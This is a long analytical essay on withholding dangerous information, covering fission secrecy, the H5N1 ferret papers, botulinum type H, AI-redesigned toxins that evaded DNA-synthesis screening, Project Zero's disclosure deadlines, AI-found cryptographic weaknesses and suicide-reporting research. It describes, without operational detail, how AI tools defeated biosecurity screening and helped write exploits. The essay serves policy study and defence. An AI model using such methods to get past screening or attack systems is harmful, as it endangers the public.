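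Joliot-Curie had not answered the letter, and in March his group announced in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard's friends then cabled a formal proposal for secrecy to Paris and London. British physicists were willing to cooperate, but the Paris group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since American reporters already knew about related work in Washington. The Columbia papers came out in April, and a week later the Paris group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. By the end of April, scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about the uses of uranium, including explosives.

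This was a nearly pure case of the unilateralist's curse. Groups in at least five countries could do the experiments, and one refusal was enough to end the plan. Even if Joliot-Curie had agreed, someone else would probably have published within months. Physicists produced about 100 papers on fission in 1939.

Secrecy became easier in 1940, when the people who could publish had fewer reasons to disagree about it. Germany occupied Paris, and two of Joliot-Curie's colleagues escaped to Britain. In the United States, the physicist Gregory Breit worked through the National Research Council to persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee had no legal power and could only ask authors to wait. Journals recorded each paper's arrival date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. The *Physical Review* printed some of the delayed papers in 1946.

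The committee could not stop rivals from having the same ideas. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, held back a letter suggesting that the common form of uranium could yield a new element suitable for a bomb. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker put much the same idea to the German army, so withholding the letter delayed Germany, the main rival, by two months at most.

Reactors need a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and in 1940 the Columbia group found that sufficiently pure graphite would work. Fermi wanted to publish the result, but Szilard and the dean, George Pegram, talked him out of it. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, tested graphite that was less pure than he realised and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, most of which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies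 repeatedly attacked.

If the Columbia result had been published, Bothe might well have checked his sample, but whether this would have changed the outcome is less certain. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out the impurity problem in 1941, but the army thought purifying enough graphite would cost too much. By 1942 it had also concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war.

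Withholding papers on fission also revealed information. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had published a discovery about fission in 1940. While serving as an officer in Voronezh in early 1942, he searched the journals in the university library for foreign scientists' responses to it. He found none, and noticed that American journals no longer contained anything on fission and that the field's leading scientists had stopped publishing. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. The Soviet government began a small programme that autumn.

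Flyorov's letter may have mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans in 1941. He also learnt from the silence only that a programme existed, and none of its results. The silence would have been less conspicuous if the missing physicists had kept publishing routine papers on other subjects.

### Bird flu, 2011–2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely passes from person to person, but it often kills the people it infects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013. In 2011 two research groups independently produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, submitted his paper to *Science*,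 and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, submitted his to *Nature*.

The American government had paid for both projects, but its funding agency did not realise how sensitive the results were until the manuscripts reached the journals. The agency then asked the NSABB, the biosecurity board whose four attributes for restricting such papers resulted from this case, for advice. The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It called this recommendation unprecedented. In 2005 it had reviewed papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus and advised open publication.

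The advice was not binding. The editors agreed to consider redaction, but only if flu researchers and people monitoring outbreaks worldwide could still get the full details. The government started looking for a secure way to provide them. In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause ended up lasting a year.

Nobody set up a restricted channel for sharing the details. The people who most needed them worked in countries where bird flu was circulating, and a WHO meeting in February found that international agreements and national laws were obstacles to giving them access. Under one of those agreements, countries provide virus samples in return for a share in the benefits of the research. Countries that had sent samples might see restricted results as a breach and stop sending more. The Congressional Research Service explains that American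 export rules were another obstacle. They exempt basic research unless the government has insisted on reviewing it for security reasons before publication, in which case a scientist might need a licence to discuss the work with a foreign colleague in the same laboratory.

Even a lawful channel might have leaked before long, since so many people would have needed the details.

Meanwhile, Fouchier clarified that his altered virus had killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways, which was also how the natural virus had killed them. Ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air did not die from it. Kawaoka's virus killed no ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help people watch for dangerous strains in nature. The board also heard a classified briefing from security officials.

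At the end of March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought that neither paper would allow misuse in the near future, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

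The six dissenters had read the same manuscript and thought that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits. The mutations that arise in nature might differ from those that arose in the laboratory, so looking for a fixed list could distract people from the ones that mattered. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Kawaoka partly agreed about the list, and advised looking for dangerous traits instead of particular mutations. One dissenter later wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, that a flawed review had led to flawed decisions. The NIH responded to his claims in a letter.

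#### Practical reasons and new science

The Congressional Research Service points out that the board never ranked its reasons, but the votes help to separate them. Six members opposed one paper and nobody opposed the other. The missing channel cannot explain that difference, because it affected both papers equally. The difference came from the science, since even the dissenters thought Kawaoka's paper was less dangerous because he had worked with less virulent strains.

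Practical reasons may have mattered much more for Fouchier's paper. In 2011 members could recommend redaction and expect a restricted channel to follow. By March 2012 there was still no channel, so redaction would have kept the details from flu researchers as well. A member who preferred redaction with a channel to full publication, and full publication to complete secrecy, would have switched from redaction to full publication between the two meetings without changing their mind about the danger. Nobody has counted how many of the twelve fit this description.

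The majority still wanted Fouchier to leave out anything that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, and they called for a secure way of sharing sensitive results in future. The editors of *Nature*, by contrast, commissioned their own assessment, which favoured publishing in full, and decided never again to consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers.

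Both papers were published by the end of June 2012, some months late but without the redactions NSABB had first proposed. The manuscript stage is also late to begin restricting information, as Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. NSABB made the same point, and a new government policy required funding agencies to look for such projects earlier. NIH reviewed 785 of its projects on the listed germs and toxins and classed ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on flu.

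### A botulinum toxin, 2013–2014

Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat poisoning with antitoxins that each work against particular types. Seven types were known in 2013, when Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported an eighth, found in bacteria from a baby with botulism. They called it type H because none of the standard antitoxins for the other seven had neutralised it in tests on mice.

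The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery but not the toxin's genetic sequence, which authors normally deposit in a public database. The plan was to withhold it until an effective treatment existed. Early reports implied that federal agencies had recommended this. Officials later clarified that government reviewers had not advised withholding the sequence, so the authors and the journal were responsible.

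The case for secrecy seemed very strong at the time. Only one laboratory had the bacteria, which came from a single patient, so outsiders were unlikely to rediscover the toxin soon. There also seemed to be no defence against it. An editor who followed the argument for withholding would probably have made the same choice.

Other laboratories needed the strain to find out whether a treatment existed, and they had to wait for it. Once government scientists had it, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in 2015 that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised the toxin completely. The products American doctors already used against botulism contained this antitoxin.

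In later experiments, the discoverers found that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin, but only at ratios of antitoxin to toxin of more than a thousand to one. They argued that patients needed something stronger and developed antibodies for the purpose. Both sets of results can be right if a normal dose of antitoxin greatly exceeds the amount of toxin in a patient's blood. The remaining disagreement would then be about the margin of safety, which matters to doctors but is a much weaker reason for hiding a sequence.

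Withholding the sequence "until there is a treatment" was therefore partly circular, because the delay in sharing also delayed the test that showed a treatment already existed. Sending the strain at once to two or three government laboratories, under a confidentiality agreement, would have given an attacker almost no help and might have settled the question in weeks. Instead, doctors and officials believed for more than a year that they had no treatment for the toxin, although their existing stocks could neutralise it.

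### AI-redesigned toxins, 2023–2025

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign a well-known toxin on a computer, as a case study for a workshop on AI and biological security. They asked DNA companies to run the new versions through their screening software. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs, tested 10,000 of the new versions, and according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, his program caught almost none.

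A National Security Council official came to the workshop, held up the paper describing the finding, and said that Horvitz probably did not want to distribute it. Horvitz's team kept the finding confidential and copied how software companies handle a newly discovered flaw, first telling the people who could repair the screening programs.

The team still had to decide whom else to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a sensible rule of thumb: anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours was already so close to the problem that the team might as well include them. The rule also implies that the secret would not last, since somebody else was likely to do those few hours of work before long.

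Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the major screening platforms had fixed the original problem within a week or two. The team also extended its tests to 62 toxins and ten viral proteins to see whether the repair worked for other substances, and the confidential work took ten months in all. If other people would have found the weakness twice a year on average, a rate chosen only for illustration, it had a 93% chance of staying secret for two weeks but only a 19% chance of staying secret for ten months. Repairing the most obvious weakness first and the general one afterwards was therefore much safer than waiting for a complete solution.

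In July 2024 the team informed an industry consortium of more than 40 companies and other organisations and gave its members the improved software, which flagged almost all of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

#### What to publish

Publishing the work was harder than the repair. Wittmann said the team wrote its paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent one and a half to two years deciding what it could include. Some advisers told them never to share such information, while others said nobody could build defences without it. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since he wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

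The authors restored much of what they had left out of the December 2024 preliminary version and put the rest in a restricted channel. For each item, they asked whether publishing it would make a malicious reader's task easier than it already was with public tools. Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, said that scientists had found even the earlier version more convincing than previous warnings because it contained data.

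Three kinds of material stayed out of the paper, in order of increasing concern:

- the redesigned sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening programs had caught
- the computer code for the whole process

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds this material and decides who may see it. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and reason for asking, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should get access, because the rules are meant to exclude only a few applicants. IBBIS gives refused applicants its reasons, which they can dispute.

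Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that IBBIS can release restricted material when the risk has fallen, and that another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper in October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to deal with an information hazard.

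These accounts date from the month the scheme opened, so they describe its rules and intentions but not how the committee has handled requests. The scheme would add little protection if the committee approved everyone, and most researchers would not bother to apply if it took six months to answer. Judging whether the scheme works requires figures on how many people applied, how many IBBIS refused and how long applicants waited.

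Independence is another weak point. Alexanian works for IBBIS and co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft, whose scientists led the study, funds the scheme. Critics of the study therefore have to ask the research team's partners for the data and promise confidentiality. This may cause no trouble in practice, but giving an outside member the power to approve critics' requests would be a simple precaution.

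Outsiders could still find the study's main gap by reading the published paper. Nobody had made the redesigned toxins, so nobody knew how many would be poisonous. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor at Newcastle University, stressed this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*. Turning a computer design into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and many of the designs may not be practical. He still considered the risk serious, because AI is likely to make those later steps easier.

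The repair will also become outdated. James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity at one of the DNA companies, noted that the AI tools in the study were two years old when it was published, and wanted someone to repeat the tests every six months. If each round took as long to publish as the first, the results would be out of date by the time they appeared. Wittmann and Alexanian both hope that other teams can reuse the procedure and decide faster.

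#### Why a channel was possible in 2025 but not in 2012

The IBBIS scheme looks like the secure channel that the NSABB had wanted thirteen years earlier, but its task was easier. Public health officials in many countries wanted the bird flu details so they could watch for a pandemic, and a treaty-like agreement gave some of those countries a claim to the results. By contrast, the DNA companies had received their fix before the toxin paper came out, so most of the people who still needed the restricted files wanted to check or extend the research. A private company was also ready to pay, and a non-profit could run the scheme without waiting for governments to agree on one.

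Other researchers now want to assign data to tiers, such as the five Biosecurity Data Levels, before anyone writes a paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) makes a similar case for restricting new pathogen data. Controls at that stage would take effect while few people had the data, but reviewers would also know less about its possible uses.

### Comparing the cases

The table treats fission as two cases, since the conditions changed so much in 1940.

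| Case | Who held the information | Chance of rediscovery | Defence | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Groups in at least five countries | Very high | None | Easy, as others could repeat the experiments |
| Fission, from 1940 | Mostly Allied scientists, with German and Soviet rivals working separately | High for ideas, lower for careful measurements | None | Within the Allied projects |
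| Bird flu | Two laboratories, reviewers, the board and, for the main result, a conference audience | High, since two groups had succeeded separately | Some vaccines and drugs | Difficult without the details |
| Botulinum toxin | One laboratory | Low | Existing antitoxin, as others later found | Impossible until others had the strain |
| AI-redesigned toxins | A small team, then companies and officials | High | Software repair, first version within two weeks | Possible through IBBIS |

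What the holders of a secret did with the time mattered more than how likely others were to rediscover it. Microsoft's team used the time to make a repair, so the toxin secret was useful even though the chance of rediscovery was high. The botulinum secret had a low chance of rediscovery but was of little use, because the time in California mostly passed while other laboratories waited. The wartime physicists had no defence to build, but they were in a race, so delaying a rival was valuable in itself. That reasoning does not apply to a journal editor who wants nobody to have the weapon.

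The bird flu board and the botulinum researchers both began with alarming facts and little outside scrutiny, and in both cases the danger looked smaller once more experts had seen the data. This suggests sharing a result through a restricted channel early, to find out how dangerous it is before deciding whether to restrict it. Two cases do not establish a rule, however, and Fermi underestimated the danger when he dismissed a chain reaction as a remote possibility.

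Famous cases give a skewed picture of journals, as the basilisk does of forums. According to the Congressional Research Service, many journal editors have screened submissions for their weapons potential since 2003 and may reject a paper for that reason. When an editor does this quietly and the author gives up, the public never hears about it. No one writes about the papers that reviewers worried about briefly and then published, either. Withholding a paper is therefore probably easier and less controversial than the famous cases suggest.

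The surviving accounts are biased. Most of what is known about the toxin project comes from the people who ran it, and they present it as a model for others. The story of the graphite measurement became famous after the Allies had won, and it makes the physicists who kept the secret look good.

No known attack has been based on the bird flu papers, which have been public for about fourteen years, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. Even if publication had added a 1% chance of such an attack every year, which would be a terrible risk to take for two papers, there would still be an 87% chance of seeing no attack in that time.

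## Software flaws: secrecy with a deadline

Microsoft's team kept the weakness in DNA screening quiet while companies repaired their programs, which is the usual way to handle a flaw in software. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a repair or a deadline. Secrecy is useful here because the maker of a program can usually remove the flaw, and once everyone has repaired it, there is no longer a reason to hide it. Coordinated disclosure also leaves better records than most other kinds of suppression. The private report, the repair and the publication all have dates, so researchers can count how often makers finished in time.

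### Who should set the date

Security researchers have long argued about how secret to keep software flaws. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once so that users can protect themselves and embarrassment pushes the maker to fix the flaw quickly. Supporters of secrecy argue that publishing before a fix exists tells attackers about a flaw that most users can't repair. In Swire's model, which compares how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders, the right choice changes when a fix becomes available.

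One compromise is to tell a software maker about a flaw privately and let it choose when to go public. Google's researchers did this for over a decade before the company formed Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed (Google Project Zero, 2019). Makers had little reason to hurry, since nobody outside knew about the flaws.

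The delay can be harmful because attackers often find the same flaws, and a slow repair gives them more time to do so.

### Project Zero's 90-day rule

Project Zero therefore sets the date itself. Its procedure has four steps.

1. A researcher sends the maker a private technical description of the flaw, which states the deadline.
2. Within about a week, Project Zero announces that it has reported something. It names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, and gives no technical detail. It added this step in July 2025.
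3. The maker has 90 days to get a repair to users.
4. Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the repair comes out.

The table shows what happens if the software's maker fixes the flaw early, fixes it late or is unwilling to fix it. The first two rows are examples from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| What happens | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| The maker releases a repair on day 47 | Day 77 |
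| The maker releases a repair on day 83 | Day 113 |
| The maker promises a repair within 14 days of the deadline and delivers it on day 100 | Day 120 at the latest |
| No repair is ready by day 90 or due in the next 14 days | Day 90 |
| The maker says it will not repair the flaw | Without further delay |

If attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90. Secrecy protects users much less in that case.

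The 30 days in the last step give users time to install the repair. A longer delay would mostly keep the details from defenders, because attackers can quickly work out the flaw by studying the repair. Project Zero regards a public change to a program's source code as roughly equivalent to announcing the flaw, even if the maker doesn't mention security. Defenders rarely have the resources to do the same analysis, so they use the published details to test whether the repair is complete and to decide how urgently to install it.

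Project Zero normally refuses to give early copies of its reports to other organisations that a flaw affects. It has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. This is a reason to keep a restricted channel small, although doing so leaves some of the people at risk uninformed.

The 2025 change is a partial remedy for delays in delivering fixes. The company that writes a fix is often not the one that delivers it. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver before the phone makers that use the chip include the fix in their own updates. Willis (2025), announcing the change for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and hopes that early notice of a flaw will prompt phone makers to ask the chip maker about it.

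An early notice might also create an attention hazard, since attackers learn from it which product to search. Willis answers that any moderately complex system has flaws, so learning that one exists doesn't help anyone find it. This seems right for big products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, had entries in November 2026 as broad as "macOS Frameworks". The same notice about a small, single-purpose program would give attackers a better clue.

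### What the deadlines have achieved

By July 2025, 2,131 flaws had come under the 90-day rule, and Project Zero had published 95 of them unfixed. It reports that makers fixed 95.5% in time. For flaws since February 2015, when it began allowing the 14-day extension, the figure is 96.9%.

The extension explains most of that improvement. Project Zero published 35 of the 204 flaws from before February 2015, or 17%, unrepaired (calculated by subtracting the later figures from the totals). After that date it published only 3% unrepaired, but makers repaired another 12% during the extension. They therefore still missed the original 90-day deadline about 15% of the time, hardly better than before, though some may have taken longer because they knew they could. The extension clearly stopped Project Zero from publishing a flaw days before its repair was due, as had happened with one maker's monthly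 updates.

These figures show that makers usually meet the deadline, but not how long they would have taken without one. As evidence that deadlines help, Project Zero reports that one maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero chose both examples itself, and there is no comparison group of similar makers that faced no deadline. Some makers have also moved Project Zero's reports ahead of reports from people who set no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero would like every researcher to set deadlines. Every report would then be urgent, so makers would have to rank reports by importance or hire more people.

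The best evidence on attacks is a study that found full disclosure made them come earlier but didn't change their total volume. If that holds generally, temporary secrecy is useful mainly because it lets people install fixes before the attacks begin.

### How AI shortens the useful period of secrecy

Project Zero argues that publishing the few flaws that aren't fixed by the deadline hardly helps attackers. A typical report describes only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and turning it into a reliable attack takes a lot more research. Anyone who can do that research could probably have found another flaw without help. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, few attackers are skilled enough to use the report but not skilled enough to find a flaw themselves.

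AI can supply the missing skill, which would put many more attackers in the middle. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (May 2026) reported that criminals had used AI to find an unknown flaw in a popular open-source system and to write code that exploited it. The attempt failed, and Google told the maker about the flaw. Google inferred the use of AI from features of the code, such as overly explanatory comments and a made-up severity rating. Those features are good evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

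AI also makes independent rediscovery more likely. In July 2026, Anthropic published a weakness that a researcher had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. A separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had attacked the same method by a different mathematical route, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a public competition that invites people to look for weaknesses, so this case may overstate how often two teams find the same flaw.

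The table shows how faster rediscovery would affect how long a secret lasts, using the formula e^(−rt). The rates are again only illustrative.

| Rediscoveries per year | Still secret after 7 days | After 90 days | After 1 year | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 88% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 96% | 61% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 89% | 23% | 0.2% | almost never |

A 90-day deadline is fairly safe at the lowest rate, but at the highest, someone else would know about most flaws before it expired. A maker that could finish a repair in a week would then protect its users far better. AI can also help makers write repairs faster, but it does less to speed up installation by users. Project Zero was still using 90 days in November 2026.

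### Google DeepMind and the old RSA keys

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, and longer keys make it harder to break. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents and the cryptographers working with them disclosed two ways to attack old 1024-bit keys with fewer resources. One makes it easier to forge a signature, and the other makes it easier to break many keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

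The first project gives a rare measurement of how quickly AI can rebuild an attack already described by others. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade report, reports that two AI agents took under four days to repeat a laboratory experiment that had taken another group five months. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and corrected their own errors. They used the equivalent of 391 years of computing on one processor core, instead of 1,380.

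Few criminals could match this, because much of the speed came from running up to 300,000 cores at once. The agents also worked against a software imitation of the signing device, on a test problem whose answer was already known. The second method is only theoretical, and its estimated saving comes from a mathematical model. Still, experts used to spend much of their time writing and debugging such code, and the agents needed no manual debugging.

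DeepMind published both findings in openly available papers. This seems reasonable, because a defence had existed for years. Anyone could switch to longer keys, and NIST, the American standards body, already advised against making new signatures with 1024-bit ones. There was no pending repair to justify a 90-day silence. Publication may also persuade owners of old equipment to replace it. Antipov does not mention whether DeepMind warned the makers of such equipment first, which would have taken little effort.

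### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a tool for finding flaws, rather than information about specific flaws. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This programme, Project Glasswing, resembles reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker, but it covers flaws that nobody has found yet.

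The head start from such a programme lasts only until a competitor releases an equally good model. eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow* cites Anthropic's estimate that Chinese developers were about 12 months behind, which would give them similar tools by 2027. OpenAI at first dismissed the restricted access as "fear-based marketing", but later limited access to its own cybersecurity model.

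If the model's main strength is turning known flaws into attacks, a head start in searching for new flaws is worth less than it seems, and getting users to install existing fixes quickly is worth more. Glasswing could only indirectly help speed up installation, and organisations outside the programme did not get the tool.

The restriction on models of this strength was also brief. In June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

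### When the repair takes years

A deadline is useful only if somebody can finish a repair before it expires. For a virus with no vaccine, waiting 90 days to publish would only delay the danger. DNA screening was an exception within biology because the first line of defence was software, which could be repaired.

Computer hardware is an intermediate case. Project Zero gives hardware companies the same 90 days, arguing that deadlines have made them invest more in security. But it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in the design of processors. This was one of ten extensions in 2,103 cases, so Project Zero has been able to make occasional exceptions without weakening the rule.

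A much harder test arose in late 2026. According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies promptly told the American government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

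The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a small correction to a program will not remove them. Fixing them means replacing the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Standards for it already exist, but each organisation has to install it in its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to do this, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Replacing the methods will not protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

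Anthropic had handled HAWK differently. According to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), that finding affected no system in use, and the company published full technical details with demonstration code. The difference makes sense because full details of the newer weaknesses could help attackers long before most users had replaced the affected systems.

#### What outsiders made of the silence

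Rumours started before any official announcement. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency said on 30 November it was examining claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading a computer scientist's prediction that AI companies were probably withholding such discoveries. On the same day, Anthropic published unrelated research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it harmless, but people confused it with the secret findings.

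Two days later the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other government bodies confirmed that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no method. Yet the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). This guidance gave outsiders a clue to what the government was hiding, as the missing sentences in the Smyth report had, and at least one cryptographer used it to infer what kind of weakness the companies had found.

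Defenders with limited time need to know which methods to replace first, but attackers can use a list of priorities to learn where to look. The government could instead tell everyone to replace all the older methods at once, which would reveal less but cost more and spread the effort over systems that may be in no danger.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues that the silence also does harm, because frightened organisations will rush the change without proper planning and testing, and may bring down important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, was calmer and said that people were reading too much into the warnings. Experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked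 modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

#### A secret without an end date

No one knows how long the weaknesses will stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests a high rate of rediscovery, although both had unusually strong models and it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. If others would find them at a rate of 0.5 times per year, the weaknesses have about a 75% chance of staying secret until the end of June 2027. At twice per year, the chance is about 32%. Even at the lower rate, others would probably find them before an organisation that needs four years had finished.

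Publishing after 90 days would therefore be reckless, but setting no date would remove the pressure that makes Project Zero's deadlines work. Slow organisations could keep postponing the change, and outsiders could not check whether the danger justified the expense. Anthropic and OpenAI could instead publish once a condition is met, such as the major browsers and banks completing the change, and set a date to review the decision if that hasn't happened. They could also let a few independent cryptographers confirm how serious the weaknesses are without revealing how to exploit them.

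## Publicity and imitation: studies of harm that rises with coverage

A news story can do harm without teaching anyone a skill, if some readers imitate what it describes. Technical details of a cryptographic weakness, by contrast, mainly help people who already want to break a code. Harm from imitation grows roughly in proportion to the audience, so an editor can still reduce it after a story is public. Researchers have studied this kind of harm most closely in news about suicide.

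### Suicides after the death of a famous person

The rise in suicides that sometimes follows media reports of suicide is called the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 20 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news reports, over periods of up to two months.

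| What the media reported | Studies | Change in suicides | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | 14 | 13% more | 8% to 18% more |
| The method a celebrity used | 11 | 30% more by the same method | 18% to 44% more |
| One more article of any kind about suicide | 5 | 0.2% more | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more |

In a country that normally has 1,000 suicides in four weeks, a 13% rise would mean 130 more deaths. The rise was larger after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of other public figures (8%), some of whom were little-known regional politicians.

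Ordinary stories could still be harmful despite the result for general reporting, which measures the effect of a single extra article, usually on suicides the next day. If fifty articles each raised suicides by 0.2%, together they would raise them by about 10%, and the confidence interval is consistent with a combined effect anywhere from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. The five studies also mixed harmful stories with harmless and possibly helpful ones.

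Researchers could not assign news coverage at random in any of these studies, so Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could not test whether the reports caused the deaths. A recession, for example, might increase both suicides and the number of articles about them. Newspapers may also write more about suicide because suicides are already rising. Both explanations are less convincing for celebrity suicides, which are unlikely to coincide with the start of a recession or a rise in other suicides. It is harder to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the death itself, because admirers might grieve just as much after a short, careful report.

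The larger rise in deaths by the same method suggests that the details in the coverage matter. Some of those people might have died by suicide anyway, using a different method, but this can't explain the rise in total suicides.

Selective publication probably inflates the 13% estimate. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found fewer studies with small or no effects than they would expect if researchers had published all their results. Their estimate fell to 10% when they added studies with a serious risk of bias. It also fell to 10% when they kept only one of three studies about the same celebrity, and the true figure may be lower than that.

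Domaradzki (2021) was more confident in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* He reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most of the research points to a causal effect. But Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe an earlier review of 55 studies in which only 36% of the findings showed the effect. Counting papers for and against is a poor way to settle this, because it gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one and treats every kind of story alike.

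#### How long the effect lasts

Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, adapted a model of infectious disease to the weeks after celebrity suicides in the United States in 2014 and 2018. The model divides living people into those who are thinking about suicide and those who are not. The memory of someone who has died can affect either group, and people with suicidal thoughts can also affect those without them. The researchers estimated the strength of each influence from weekly suicides and from calls to the national crisis line.

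After the 2014 death, people who were already suicidal became about three times as responsive to the memory of those who had died. This influence and the others returned to normal within two weeks, but the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer. If that is right, a newspaper needs its reporting rules in place before a famous person dies, because a correction a month later would come too late.

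The estimates depend on uncertain assumptions. Shaman and colleagues assumed that contagion normally accounts for 10% of suicides, which is near the top of the range earlier researchers found for clusters among young people. They also used calls to the crisis line to measure suicidal thinking, but calls can rise because news reports print the number, so an increase may partly reflect people getting help. The effect also differs between countries. Researchers found more suicides in Canada and Australia after the 2014 death, but no significant increase in England and Wales.

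### Reporting guidelines and what followed them

If coverage causes some of these deaths, better coverage should reduce their number. The best-known attempt began in Vienna in mid-1987, when the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote media guidelines and asked news outlets to minimise or stop reporting suicides. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck (1998) followed one group of suicides and attempts in the city and counted 19 in the first half of that year and three in the second. Sonneck and colleagues (1994) found that suicides in this group stayed about 75% lower for five years.

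If the risk had been the same in both halves of 1987, a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 2,300 times. But that calculation assumes the events were independent, and imitation would make them cluster, so large swings would be more common. The numbers had also been rising since 1984, and an unusually high count often falls on its own. A five-year fall is harder to explain this way. But Sonneck and colleagues found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports, which weakens the theory that the reports had been triggering them.

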